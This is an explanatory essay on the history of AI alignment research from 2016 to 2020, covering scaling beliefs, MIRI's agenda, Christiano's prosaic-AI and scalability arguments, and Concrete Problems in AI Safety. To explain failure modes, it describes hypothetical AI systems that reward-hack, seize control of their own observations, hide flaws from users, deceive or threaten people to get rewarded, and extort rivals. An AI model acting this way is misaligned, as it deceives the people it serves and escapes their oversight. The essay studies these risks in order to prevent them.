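# Alignment methods meant to keep working as AI models grow: the research choices of 2016–2020

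## The researchers, the terms and the choice they faced in 2016

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what people want. Between 2016 and 2020, a small group of machine-learning researchers, most of them at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, worked on it assuming that existing techniques, run with far more computing power, might produce very capable AI. They looked for safety methods that would keep working as AI systems became more capable, without needing a new insight at each step. OpenAI later used the best-known result, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in 2022.

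In 2016 the more developed programme of research on very capable AI was mathematical and deliberately looked beyond the systems that existed then. Many machine-learning researchers had little interest in either approach. The group's choice depended partly on what its members believed about scaling, which means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models while keeping the techniques largely the same.

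### Some machine-learning terms

Suppose a shop wants a program to answer emails from its customers.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It can take an email as a list of numbers, multiply and add them through a series of layers, and output a result such as the probability that the email is a complaint. The parameters start at random values, so the first results are useless. In training, the computer runs the network on emails that a person has already sorted, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After a great many shifts, the network sorts new emails fairly well, although nobody has written a rule for recognising a complaint. Deep learning means doing this with many layers.

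Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a network. It is measured in floating point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a computer multiplying or adding two numbers (Filan 2024, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*). A simple network with a million parameters needs about two million operations per email, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training takes roughly three times that, because the computer must also work out which way to shift each parameter. One training pass through ten million emails takes about 60 trillion operations.

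Answering emails is harder than sorting them because a reply has no single correct version to copy. For this task, the shop could use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The program's policy is its rule for choosing a reply to each email. A reward function scores the result, for instance using the customer's rating from one to five stars. The program tries different replies, and training shifts the policy towards those that scored well, to maximize the expected total reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the policy.

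A policy that refunds every customer in full will get five-star ratings but ruin the shop. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score on the stated reward in a way its designer did not intend. Much of the work of 2016–2020 was an attempt to replace the hand-written reward function with something closer to what people want.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. After "I am sorry that your parcel", it should give "arrived" a much higher probability than "sings". The probability of a whole reply is the product of these word probabilities, and the model writes a reply by picking likely words one after another. Developers first train the model on large amounts of general text (pretraining), then adjust it (fine-tuning) on a smaller set of examples or ratings, such as the shop's own. In 2016 language models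 were a side interest for most of the people below, whose early experiments used video games and simulated robots.

### The people

"Scaling-minded" is a label applied in hindsight, and it fits some of them better than others.

It fits Dario Amodei best. Amodei trained as a biophysicist and joined the Chinese company Baidu in late 2014 to work on speech recognition with Andrew Ng. He told Fridman in *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024) that he tried making the networks larger, adding data and training for longer, and that the systems kept getting better, though he did not measure the effect precisely. He went on to Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and in 2016 to OpenAI. His accounts of when he became convinced about scaling differ slightly. He told Fridman that it happened between 2014 and 2017, and he recalls writing a 2017 document titled "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis".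 But he told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that his view in 2019 was "a 50/50 thing". The two accounts are consistent if being convinced meant giving scaling much better odds than his colleagues did.

Chris Olah had the next desk at Google Brain and also moved to OpenAI. He studies interpretability, or what goes on inside a neural network, and the label fits him mostly by association. He was among those who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in early 2021. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Amodei describes that group's bet as "scaling plus safety" and its members as empirically minded, many with physics backgrounds.

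Paul Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory at Berkeley in 2017 and then joined OpenAI, where he eventually led the team that worked on aligning language models. He knew the mathematical programme first-hand, having written a technical report for its home institute in 2014. In a 2021 interview with Filan, he defined alignment as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". He also gave a 5 to 10% chance that AI would make most human work much faster within ten years, perhaps 25% within twenty and 50% within forty, so he was evidently not sure that scaling would soon be enough. He asked what alignment would require if known techniques did turn out to be enough.

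John Schulman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before finishing his doctorate at Berkeley. He told Manke in a 2023 interview that he had started in robotics but grown unhappy with it because every demonstration needed so much of its own engineering. Deep learning seemed to offer more robust systems through training on lots of data, and he helped pioneer deep reinforcement learning. He co-wrote the 2016 list of safety problems, but began working on training with human feedback only around the time GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, had finished training.

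Geoffrey Irving, who has a Stanford doctorate in computer science and screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *WALL•E*, co-led a Google Brain project on proving theorems with neural networks, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. At OpenAI he led the Reflection team, one of four safety teams listed on a slide in *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), along with Clarity, Foresight and Robustness. He later worked at DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and Reed introduces him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning superintelligence.

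At DeepMind in London, Shane Legg had believed in scaling longer than any of them. He told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He reasoned that if computing power and data both grow exponentially, an algorithm that can use them becomes increasingly valuable, so people will look for one and probably find it. Better algorithms also make data and compute more valuable, which attracts more investment. In 2011, before deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, Legg published a forecast for human-level AI with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. But he was also a theorist, and his thesis offered a mathematical definition of intelligence.

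Jan Leike worked with Legg on *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which is about how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". The label applies to Leike because of that research direction.

### Theory first: the MIRI agenda

The mathematical programme came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. MIRI's agenda dates from December 2014, and *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each main problem area. The questions are about ideal reasoning and mostly leave out practical computing limits. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, an outside assessment, describes the aim as a complete and well-justified account of how an AI could think and choose its actions to bring about a chosen result in the world.

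*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the problems, including logical uncertainty. For example, a person can know every part of a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes and still not know which chute the ball will reach, because working it out takes too long. Any real reasoner faces this kind of uncertainty nearly all the time, but standard probability theory cannot represent it, because the theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of what it believes.

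Decision theory supplies another. Two identical programs play a game in which each may cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In standard causal reasoning, each program treats the other's move as fixed, so it defects, because defecting always scores one point more. But identical programs make identical choices, so the only possible outcomes are 2 points each or 1 point each, and causal reasoning leads to the worse one. A better theory would need an account of what "would happen" if a program did something that it will not in fact do, and nobody had a satisfactory one, least of all for programs that are similar but not identical.

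The third problem concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. Ray Solomonoff's classic idealised theory of learning places the learner outside its environment, where it receives one bit of data at a time and weighs every computable explanation by its simplicity. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world and can alter that hardware. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent which maximises a reward defined on its observations will do best by seizing control of those observations. This is the most general form of reward hacking, and it connects the mathematical programme to the shop's problem with the refunds.

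One reason to begin with theory was that testing cannot establish safety when the stakes are high enough. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up the signal of a nearby computer. Tests in a simulation without radio waves would never have revealed this. Soares and Fallenstein also argue that researchers cannot safely hand the core problems of alignment to an AI they do not yet trust.

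Soares (2015), writing in *MIRI's Approach* when MIRI had three researchers, also judges whether a problem is ready for practical work by asking whether anyone could solve it with a computer the size of Jupiter. Chess has passed this test since 1950, when Claude Shannon described how to search the tree of possible moves, and practical chess programs followed from that idea. The goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible failed, because nobody knew how to write a program that finds the diamonds in its own model of the world, let alone one that still finds them after that model's physics has changed.

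In the comments on that essay, Jacob Cannell argued for experiments instead. He compared machine learning to computer graphics, where people use many approximations and judge them by trying them out. He proposed testing safety on a population of childlike AI systems, long before any was superintelligent, and building on the safest designs. Soares answered that the builders of rule-based expert systems in the 1970s could have said the same about their tangle of special cases, before Judea Pearl and others worked out a proper theory of probabilistic reasoning. Cannell replied that this theory had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, and that neural networks were now replacing them in most.

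Cannell was more right about the history. But Soares and Fallenstein had already accepted that people might build very capable systems from poorly understood parts. They doubted that anyone could then align them. The success of scaling does not refute that doubt, though it leaves less time to develop a theory.

MIRI itself accepted the point about time. In July 2016 it announced a second agenda, for the case where advanced AI comes fairly soon and descends from existing machine learning, and assigned it about half of its researchers' time. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) compares this agenda with the list of practical problems that Amodei, Olah and others had published five weeks earlier. It describes the foundations agenda as starting from the long-term problems that people understand least, and the practical list as starting from the problems that apply most readily to present systems. The second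 agenda and the practical list still share several topics, including how a person can oversee a system whose work is hard to judge.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Machine learning already had a different approach, inverse reinforcement learning, for which Ng and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour, such as that of the shop's best clerk, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour earns at least as much expected reward as any alternative. A program can then pursue the inferred reward.

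Many reward functions pass this test, including one that assigns zero to everything, since every policy then does equally well. The method therefore needs further assumptions to choose among candidates. It also needs some account of the clerk's mistakes, or it will treat them as evidence of what the clerk wants. It depends on someone who can already do the task reasonably well, which is a problem if the aim is to supervise systems that do what no person can. Soares and Fallenstein considered the technique "a good start" that left many questions open.

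### A subject most researchers left alone

The most common view in 2016 was probably that none of this work was needed yet. Schulman told Manke that it "seemed crazy" to talk about human-level AI when OpenAI began, and that he joined partly because people there could talk about it. Legg recalls that DeepMind's first safety researcher, hired around 2013, would take the job only part-time because he feared that dropping his other work would hurt his career. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company published, one speaker remembers talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the 2016 list. Another remembers asking advisers that year how to help with AI safety. Some told him or her that the work required great skill in decision theory, while others said that very powerful AI did not seem to be coming.

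These people were speaking years later, after events had favoured them, and may remember the doubters more vividly than the sympathisers. The part-time hire and the 20 conversations are at least specific details. They also help explain the form of the early work, because a researcher who wanted colleagues to join had good reason to choose problems they could recognise and run experiments on.

### The projects in order

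- June 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the list of practical problems.
- June 2017: *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind.
- May 2018: *AI Safety via Debate*, from OpenAI.
- October 2018: OpenAI's first experiments with iterated amplification, in which a person and copies of a model together produce the answers that train the model further.
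- November 2018: DeepMind's proposal for recursive reward modelling, which uses trained models to help people judge more capable ones.
- February 2019: GPT-2, OpenAI's first widely noticed language model.
- September 2019: OpenAI's first fine-tuning of language models on human comparisons.
- January 2020: *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which measured how prediction improves with size, data and compute.
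- May 2020: GPT-3.
- September 2020: *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*.
- December 2020: a report on OpenAI's debate experiments with human participants, and on an obstacle they ran into.

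## What they expected of scaling and why it favoured methods that keep working

In November 2016 Christiano published an essay on what he called prosaic AI, meaning AI that can do what people do and that developers build from known techniques, without any new idea about how intelligence works. He thought that aligning such systems should probably be the largest part of alignment research. Other members of the group gave their reasons in interviews and blog posts, but this essay and its companion pieces contain the fullest argument for preferring such work to foundational theory, which requires little confidence in scaling.

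### Christiano's argument

The argument begins with Christiano's claim that known techniques had a more than 10% chance of being enough to build human-level AI. He knew of no convincing argument against this, and over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required understanding how to think. He added that someone in 1990, forced to describe a concrete route to human-level AI, could easily have given the same family of methods a 10 to 20% chance. This is a guess about what people would have said, so it is weak evidence, but an estimate of one in ten does not need strong evidence.

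If known techniques might be enough to build systems that outperform people, researchers can already state the alignment problem for those systems. In 2016 a programmer could write a reinforcement learner that might outperform people, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment. But nobody could write code that would make such a learner carry out its owners' wishes, unless those wishes amounted to something a computer can easily calculate, such as a game score. Christiano imagined a reinforcement learner running a company for profit. While the learner is weak, the shareholders benefit and the law restrains it. A much stronger one could sell cheaper goods, but it could also influence governments and extort rivals, and the shareholders would keep the proceeds only as long as they controlled its hardware and reward signal.

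Christiano argued against waiting to learn what powerful AI would look like, as many researchers preferred to do. Prosaic AI, by definition, would involve no deep new idea, so waiting would mostly reveal details such as network layout and training tricks. He also argued that knowing these details in advance would help only to a limited extent. If the right alignment method depends on which of several network designs powerful AI uses, and the most likely design has a one-in-four chance, a researcher who assumes that design now has a one-in-four chance of doing useful work. Knowing the design in advance could therefore speed up the research by a factor of four at most.

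He did acknowledge that having the finished AI to experiment on might make researchers several times more efficient, but he probably still underrated this benefit. The group later built large language models partly to test its methods on them, and some of the most informative experiments were impossible before those models existed.

If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on alignment by then, so each hour of work counts for more. Christiano guessed that an hour would be perhaps ten times as valuable if AI came within fifteen years as if it came later. An early arrival would also make prosaic AI more likely, since there would be less time to discover something fundamentally new.

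His last premise is that competition will lead some developers to build the unsafe version of a system if the safe version costs much more or does much less.

Christiano also considered how the work might be wasted. If alignment is very easy, researchers should quickly find at least a candidate solution and move on. If powerful AI is not prosaic, it will probably still use many of the same techniques, and some of the work will carry over.

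### An illustrative sum

Christiano did not combine his numbers, but a short sum shows how they work together. Suppose there is a chance *p* that prosaic AI arrives within fifteen years, and that otherwise AI arrives later and is of some other kind. Let an hour of relevant research be worth 1 in the later case and 10 in the early case. The early case then carries this share of the expected value:

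10*p* / (10*p* + (1 − *p*))

If *p* is 15%, the share is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.85), or about 64%. So a researcher who gives early prosaic AI only a 15% chance could still have good reason to spend most of their working time on it.

The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Chance of early prosaic AI | Share if early work is worth 3 times as much | Share if early work is worth 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
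| 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 15% | 35% | 64% |
| 30% | 56% | 81% |

The calculation also equates "prosaic" with "early", which Christiano did not. His figure of more than 10% was for prosaic AI at any date. If prosaic AI has a 15% chance of arriving, and half of that chance falls within fifteen years, it carries about 49% of the value. The multiplier of ten is a guess based on the rule of thumb that later hours spent on a problem achieve less than earlier ones.

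A bigger omission is the chance that the work succeeds. If an hour spent on prosaic AI achieves only a tenth as much as an hour on some other kind, the tenfold advantage disappears and the share falls from 64% to 15%. The share falls below half even if the hour on prosaic AI achieves a little under three-fifths as much. MIRI's main objection was about this quantity.

### A test for whether a method will keep working

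The argument is about which systems to work on. To judge the methods themselves, Christiano used scalability, which he described in another essay, *Scalable AI control*, on the website Arbital. ("AI control" was his earlier name for alignment.) A scalable method keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable, though it may need some adapting. Christiano accepted methods that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or that took a fixed amount of work to apply to each new problem. He ruled out methods that would need new insights.

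"More capable" could mean many things, so he began with kinds of progress that were easy to foresee: faster computers, better optimisation, and richer models that are easier to train. In reinforcement learning, all of these produce systems that are better at getting a high score on whatever signal trains them. This suggests testing a method by asking whether it would still give people what they want if the system always picked the output with the highest possible score.

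Christiano applied the test to an obvious method, giving the user a button that controls the learner's reward. The user asks for something, the learner tries, and the user presses the button when satisfied. This is sensible when the learner is weak.

Suppose the learner is a world-class party planner, rewarded for how good its plan looks to a user who cannot tell a very good plan from one that only looks very good. A planner that can think of ten plans will probably offer one that is both attractive and sound. A planner that can search through billions will find some that look excellent but hide a serious flaw, such as a hall with no heating. If one of those looks even slightly better than the best honest plan, the ideal score-maximiser picks it. It would also deceive or threaten the user if that got the button pressed more often. Yet the same planner would use its full ability to throw a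 profitable party if its own income depended on it. Christiano defined the control problem as this gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other goals.

Imitation fails differently, by reproducing human limitations. A developer could build a self-driving car by recording an expert's driving, training a model to predict what the expert would do from the sensor data, and having the car do what the model predicts. Christiano assumed for the sake of argument that this gives acceptable driving. But people take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, even when they expect the car in front to slow down, and a perfect imitator copies the delay. At 30 metres a second, a car travels nine metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. A better learning algorithm only makes the copy more exact. A car trained to arrive quickly and smoothly without crashing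 can brake at once, so developers who want good driving will abandon the imitator.

Training with the reward button becomes dangerous as the learner improves. The imitator stays about as safe as its teacher but becomes obsolete, and Christiano counted both outcomes as failures.

He credited the central idea to MIRI, whose slightly broader version allowed the system to optimise any precisely defined objective. So the people who moved away from MIRI's mathematics still used one of its ideas, applying it to methods they could program.

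A method can pass the test in theory and still produce a system that misbehaves, because training produces a policy that scored well in the situations it met during training, not literally a system that picks the highest-scoring output. Such a policy need not aim at the reward, and it may behave quite differently in new situations. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides with the same title as the essay, listed "robust learning" as a separate unsolved problem.

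He also did not mean the test as a forecast. It assumes that reinforcement learning, broadly understood, stays dominant, which he called plausible but unlikely, and that nobody makes progress in designing rewards, which he called implausible. His best guess was that doing nothing special would turn out fine, because people would learn to make AI do what they want by the time they could make it do anything impressive. He compared himself to an engineer working on the safety of a future car. The engineer keeps working even though the finished car will surely have all reasonable safety features, because someone has to think about how it might crash in order to invent them.

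### Safe systems that can compete

The slides draw a general requirement from the failure of the imitation driver. They start from a "benchmark AI", meaning whatever system developers would build if they ignored alignment. The task is to find a procedure that takes the ingredients of that system and produces an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient, and remains so as the ingredients improve. Christiano noted that each possible kind of AI poses a different problem. One slide shows the start of a short program whose main function, "hopefully_aligned_agent", has only three dots as its body.

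Nobody has much reason to refuse such a procedure if researchers find one. Otherwise, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and the remaining problem has to be solved through law and politics. How hard that is depends on how close the researchers came. A safe system that costs 1% more needs only mild regulation or a responsible customer. If it does half as much work for the same money, every developer who uses it has to trust that the others will too. In the November 2016 essay, Christiano worried that a few defectors with very powerful systems could quickly overtake an honest majority that had held theirs back.

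This requirement separated him from MIRI at least as much as any view about neural networks. In an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he called competitiveness "a key desideratum" and said that MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing. People at MIRI had talked, for example, of asking an AI to copy a strawberry without doing much else to the world. If one such system could make the world safe, it would not matter that rival systems were better at other jobs. Christiano thought alignment was easier than MIRI did, so he could ask more of a solution.

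He may have asked too much. A method that slows AI down considerably is still useful if governments or companies can agree to use it, and a researcher who rejects every such method may reject the only ones that work. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this sort of agreement. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, developers would commit to not exceeding certain levels of performance until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough.

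The early response supports Christiano's suspicion of such arrangements, however. A safety rule that burdens developers gives them a reason to look for a way round it. Pachocki's preferred measure covers only pretraining, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which has alignment problems of its own.

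### MIRI's objection

Christiano's main complaint about MIRI's research programme was that nobody could settle arguments about it. The programme started from a long-term picture of how people might align advanced AI and worked back to the mathematics it required. Most of the researchers he knew who objected to the programme did not find that picture plausible. As he pointed out in the Arbital essay, even a spectacular success with the mathematics would not have changed their minds. People can also disagree about where existing techniques are heading, but they can use running systems as evidence.

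MIRI's researchers had a more basic objection to his work, which was that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. They believed the most likely way to get aligned AI was to understand intelligence much more deeply first, and that people would be in serious trouble if they built AI without that understanding.

One of Christiano's two replies in 2016 was that nobody was entitled to much confidence on the point. Showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution, much as showing that a computer system is secure requires ruling out every attack. MIRI's arguments came nowhere near that standard.

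His other reply was that if MIRI was right, people badly needed to know it. In that case, they could not plan to build prosaic AI first and catch up on alignment later, and would have to rely on coordination to avoid catastrophe. Strong evidence that aligning prosaic AI was infeasible might persuade AI researchers to take another approach, or to discuss the kind of agreement that hard-to-align AI would require. Seriously trying to solve the problem was a way to get that evidence.

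By the 2019 interview neither side had changed the other's mind much. Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the problem completely on paper, with no extra engineering, and guessed that MIRI's figure was close to zero. He based his optimism partly on experience with algorithms. He said that many problems that are not provably impossible are solved within a year, and many of the rest within ten or a hundred years. He described MIRI's researchers as believing that doing something right is generally much harder than doing it at all, especially for a large organisation working by trial and error.

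They also pointed to evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people with goals of their own. Christiano wondered whether a breeder who deliberately selected for friendliness could produce a docile animal slightly smarter than a human, which would then help breed the next one. MIRI doubted that the friendliness would survive large changes in intelligence.

The reply about confidence is sound, but it also applies to his own side. Calling a method scalable means claiming that no future system, however capable, will break it. Anyone who claims this must also rule out every attack, and people who make such claims in computer security have a poor record. His experience with algorithms helps only a little, because it mostly concerns problems with a clean mathematical statement, and he said himself that messier problems are more likely to need a lot of effort.

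The evidence from failed attempts would have to convince people, because a long run of failures is easy to read as a sign that the work needs more time and money. Christiano saw that this mattered. He told AI Impacts that he might become almost as pessimistic as MIRI if he thought the problem was insoluble and expected that nobody would ever explain why better than MIRI already could.

Still, the objection is a better argument for coordination or delay than for foundational theory. If prosaic AI comes early and nobody can align it, a mathematical account of ideal reasoning helps only if it is ready in time and changes what developers build. MIRI's own turn towards machine-learning problems in 2016 suggests that it was not counting on that.

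### How firmly they expected scaling to work

The best evidence comes from documents written at the time. During its legal dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI (2024) released some emails by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, one of the strongest believers in large neural networks. In February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas", and that large clusters of computers were worth having but less important.

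By July 2017 he had changed his emphasis. He wrote that the earliest ideas about neural networks had been right all along but had needed modern hardware, and that hardware costing less than $10 billion might be enough for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He also thought that several key ideas were still missing, and expected researchers to find them once they could run big enough experiments quickly. His view differs slightly from the prosaic case, in which no new ideas are necessary. He expected that within three years robotics would be completely solved, AI would prove a long-standing conjecture, and AI would consistently win programming competitions. None of this had happened by July 2020.

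Amodei's view is harder to date. His "Big Blob of Compute" memo argued that clever new techniques matter little and that only a few things do. He told Patel in 2026 that he thinks he listed seven:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. how long the training lasts
5. an objective, such as predicting the next word or earning a reward, that can go on driving improvement at any scale
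6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable while it trains

The fifth item bears on alignment because Amodei counts rewards based on human judgments among the objectives that can fill this role. If that is right, learning from human feedback is a safety method that can also be scaled, so it would benefit from the same growth in compute that makes safety urgent.

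He dates the memo to 2017, but it could be from 2018. In the same interview he says that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, had just come out when he wrote it, and OpenAI released that model in June 2018. He also speaks of his colleague Alec Radford working on GPT-1 in 2017, so he may have meant the unreleased project. He says that "The Bitter Lesson", a March 2019 essay by Rich Sutton that makes a similar argument, followed "a couple years later", which fits 2017 better.

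Amodei said in an earlier interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he first thought the pattern he had seen in speech recognition was specific to speech. Shortly before OpenAI began, Sutskever told him that "the models, they just want to learn", and over the next few years he saw the same pattern in robotics and in the video game Dota. GPT-1 convinced him about language because, after training only to predict text, it needed just a little further training to do many other tasks. But at CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, he dated the recognition of scaling to 2019 and 2020 and stressed how unlikely it had seemed.

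He recalls giving scaling 50/50 odds in 2019, and he told Patel that even those were much better than anyone else thought. By 2026 he saw a 90% chance that AI would reach the level of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

The group's main public evidence about compute was OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis of the largest training runs since 2012. It measures them in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day, or about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the boom in 2012, trained on two graphics chips for five to six days. If the chips were busy about a third of the time, that comes to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. A direct count of the operations gives 0.0054, so the two estimates agree well.

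AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used about 300,000 times as much. That is some 18 doublings in a little over five years, or one every 3.4 months, where a doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase. (The first version, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes, had a doubling every 3.5 months and compared it with an eighteen-month doubling, which would have given a twelvefold increase.)

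OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long this growth would last, but that it would be a mistake to feel sure it would stop soon. It argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start working on safety. OpenAI was wise not to predict that the growth would continue. The largest runs in 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars, and the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing hardware. Starting from $5 million, tenfold growth each year at constant prices would pass a trillion dollars in little more than five years. Carey (2018) pointed out within two months, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, that such growth would soon become unaffordable.

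The trend OpenAI had published ended almost at once, although the broader expectation behind it held up well. A later critique, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both appeared in those years.

Apart from Sutskever's emails, most of what these people wrote at the time seems to treat AGI through scaling as a possibility worth preparing for rather than a firm prediction. In July 2017 Amodei told jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, that AGI might take a long time, in which case people would probably have time to learn how to specify complex goals. If it needed only extensions of existing methods "and a lot of scaling", the risk was much higher. Christiano's argument needed only a one-in-ten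 chance, and he never firmly believed in short timelines. Notes to a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, give his figures as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

Christiano and Amodei hedged in different ways. Christiano expected alignment work on known techniques to carry over to other kinds of AI. Amodei chose problems worth solving for ordinary machine learning too. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the work might prove irrelevant to safety and "mostly just ML work", and that he would be pretty happy with that.

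Amodei also had a looser idea than Christiano of what it meant for safety research to last. He wanted problems that exist both in present systems and in very powerful ones, so that researchers could test ideas now and update their techniques as the systems grew. He did not think that anyone could yet identify all the problems that only powerful systems would have. Christiano's definition of scalable excluded methods that need new insights at each stage, but Amodei considered that need a normal part of research, provided that someone found the insights in time.

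### Scaling in late 2026

The broad expectation has proved right. The most capable systems of 2026 are neural networks that developers pretrain on huge amounts of data and then improve, largely through reinforcement learning. Their designs have changed a good deal since 2016, but they recognisably descend from the techniques of that year. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki describes AI development similarly and tracks it with a single number, log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models that scored below 0.8 had what he calls transformative capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

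Progress was uneven. In late 2024 headlines declared scaling dead, and in 2025 GPT-4.5 disappointed many people and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributed the pause to a temporary chip shortage and newly discovered, more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. OpenAI's figures show both the pause and its end. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also concludes that pretraining has not plateaued. The exact shape of the curve is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI used little test data. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,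 relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape may be an artefact of the measurement, but thinks this unlikely.

More compute explains only part of the acceleration. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in both research and compute, Free Press Journal reports. Better data also contributed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. At least at that scale, the result agrees with Amodei's memo, which included the quality and breadth of data on its list and played down clever techniques.

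Some prominent researchers still think this approach will not reach human-level intelligence. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and Sutskever, who now says the field is back in an "age of research", though with big computers. The article finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

Reinforcement learning has become more important than Christiano expected. OpenAI's pretraining stood nearly still from 2023 to late 2025, and its models improved almost entirely through post-training. Lorica compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Christiano had built his test on the assumption that reinforcement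 learning would remain dominant, though he thought this unlikely. Developers now spend heavily on making models better at earning high scores, so a method that works only while the model is bad at this is a more immediate problem than it was in 2016.

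## Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016)

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed safety problems that people could start experimenting on at once. It covers accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of an AI system. Amodei and Olah wrote it with Christiano, Schulman, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Dan Mané of Google Brain. They published it in June 2016, five months before Christiano's essay on prosaic AI.

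"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, so that even a perfect learner would do harm. The designer may know the right objective, or know whom to ask, but find it impractical to check often, so the system has to guess from a few samples. Or the objective may be right, but the system does harm because it is still learning or has learned from poor data. The paper grouped five problems under these three causes and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

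| Cause | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Objective too costly to check | Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it cannot ask about every object |
| Faulty learning | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
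| Faulty learning | Distributional shift | Use factory-strength chemicals in an office |

### Side effects, exploration and unfamiliar surroundings

A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the world. The simplest version measures how far the room is from its starting state, but a robot with that penalty would also try to stop other people from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. "Nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box, since letting go could do more damage than carrying on. The penalty also depends on how the program describes the room, since a spinning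 fan might count as constant or as constantly changing.

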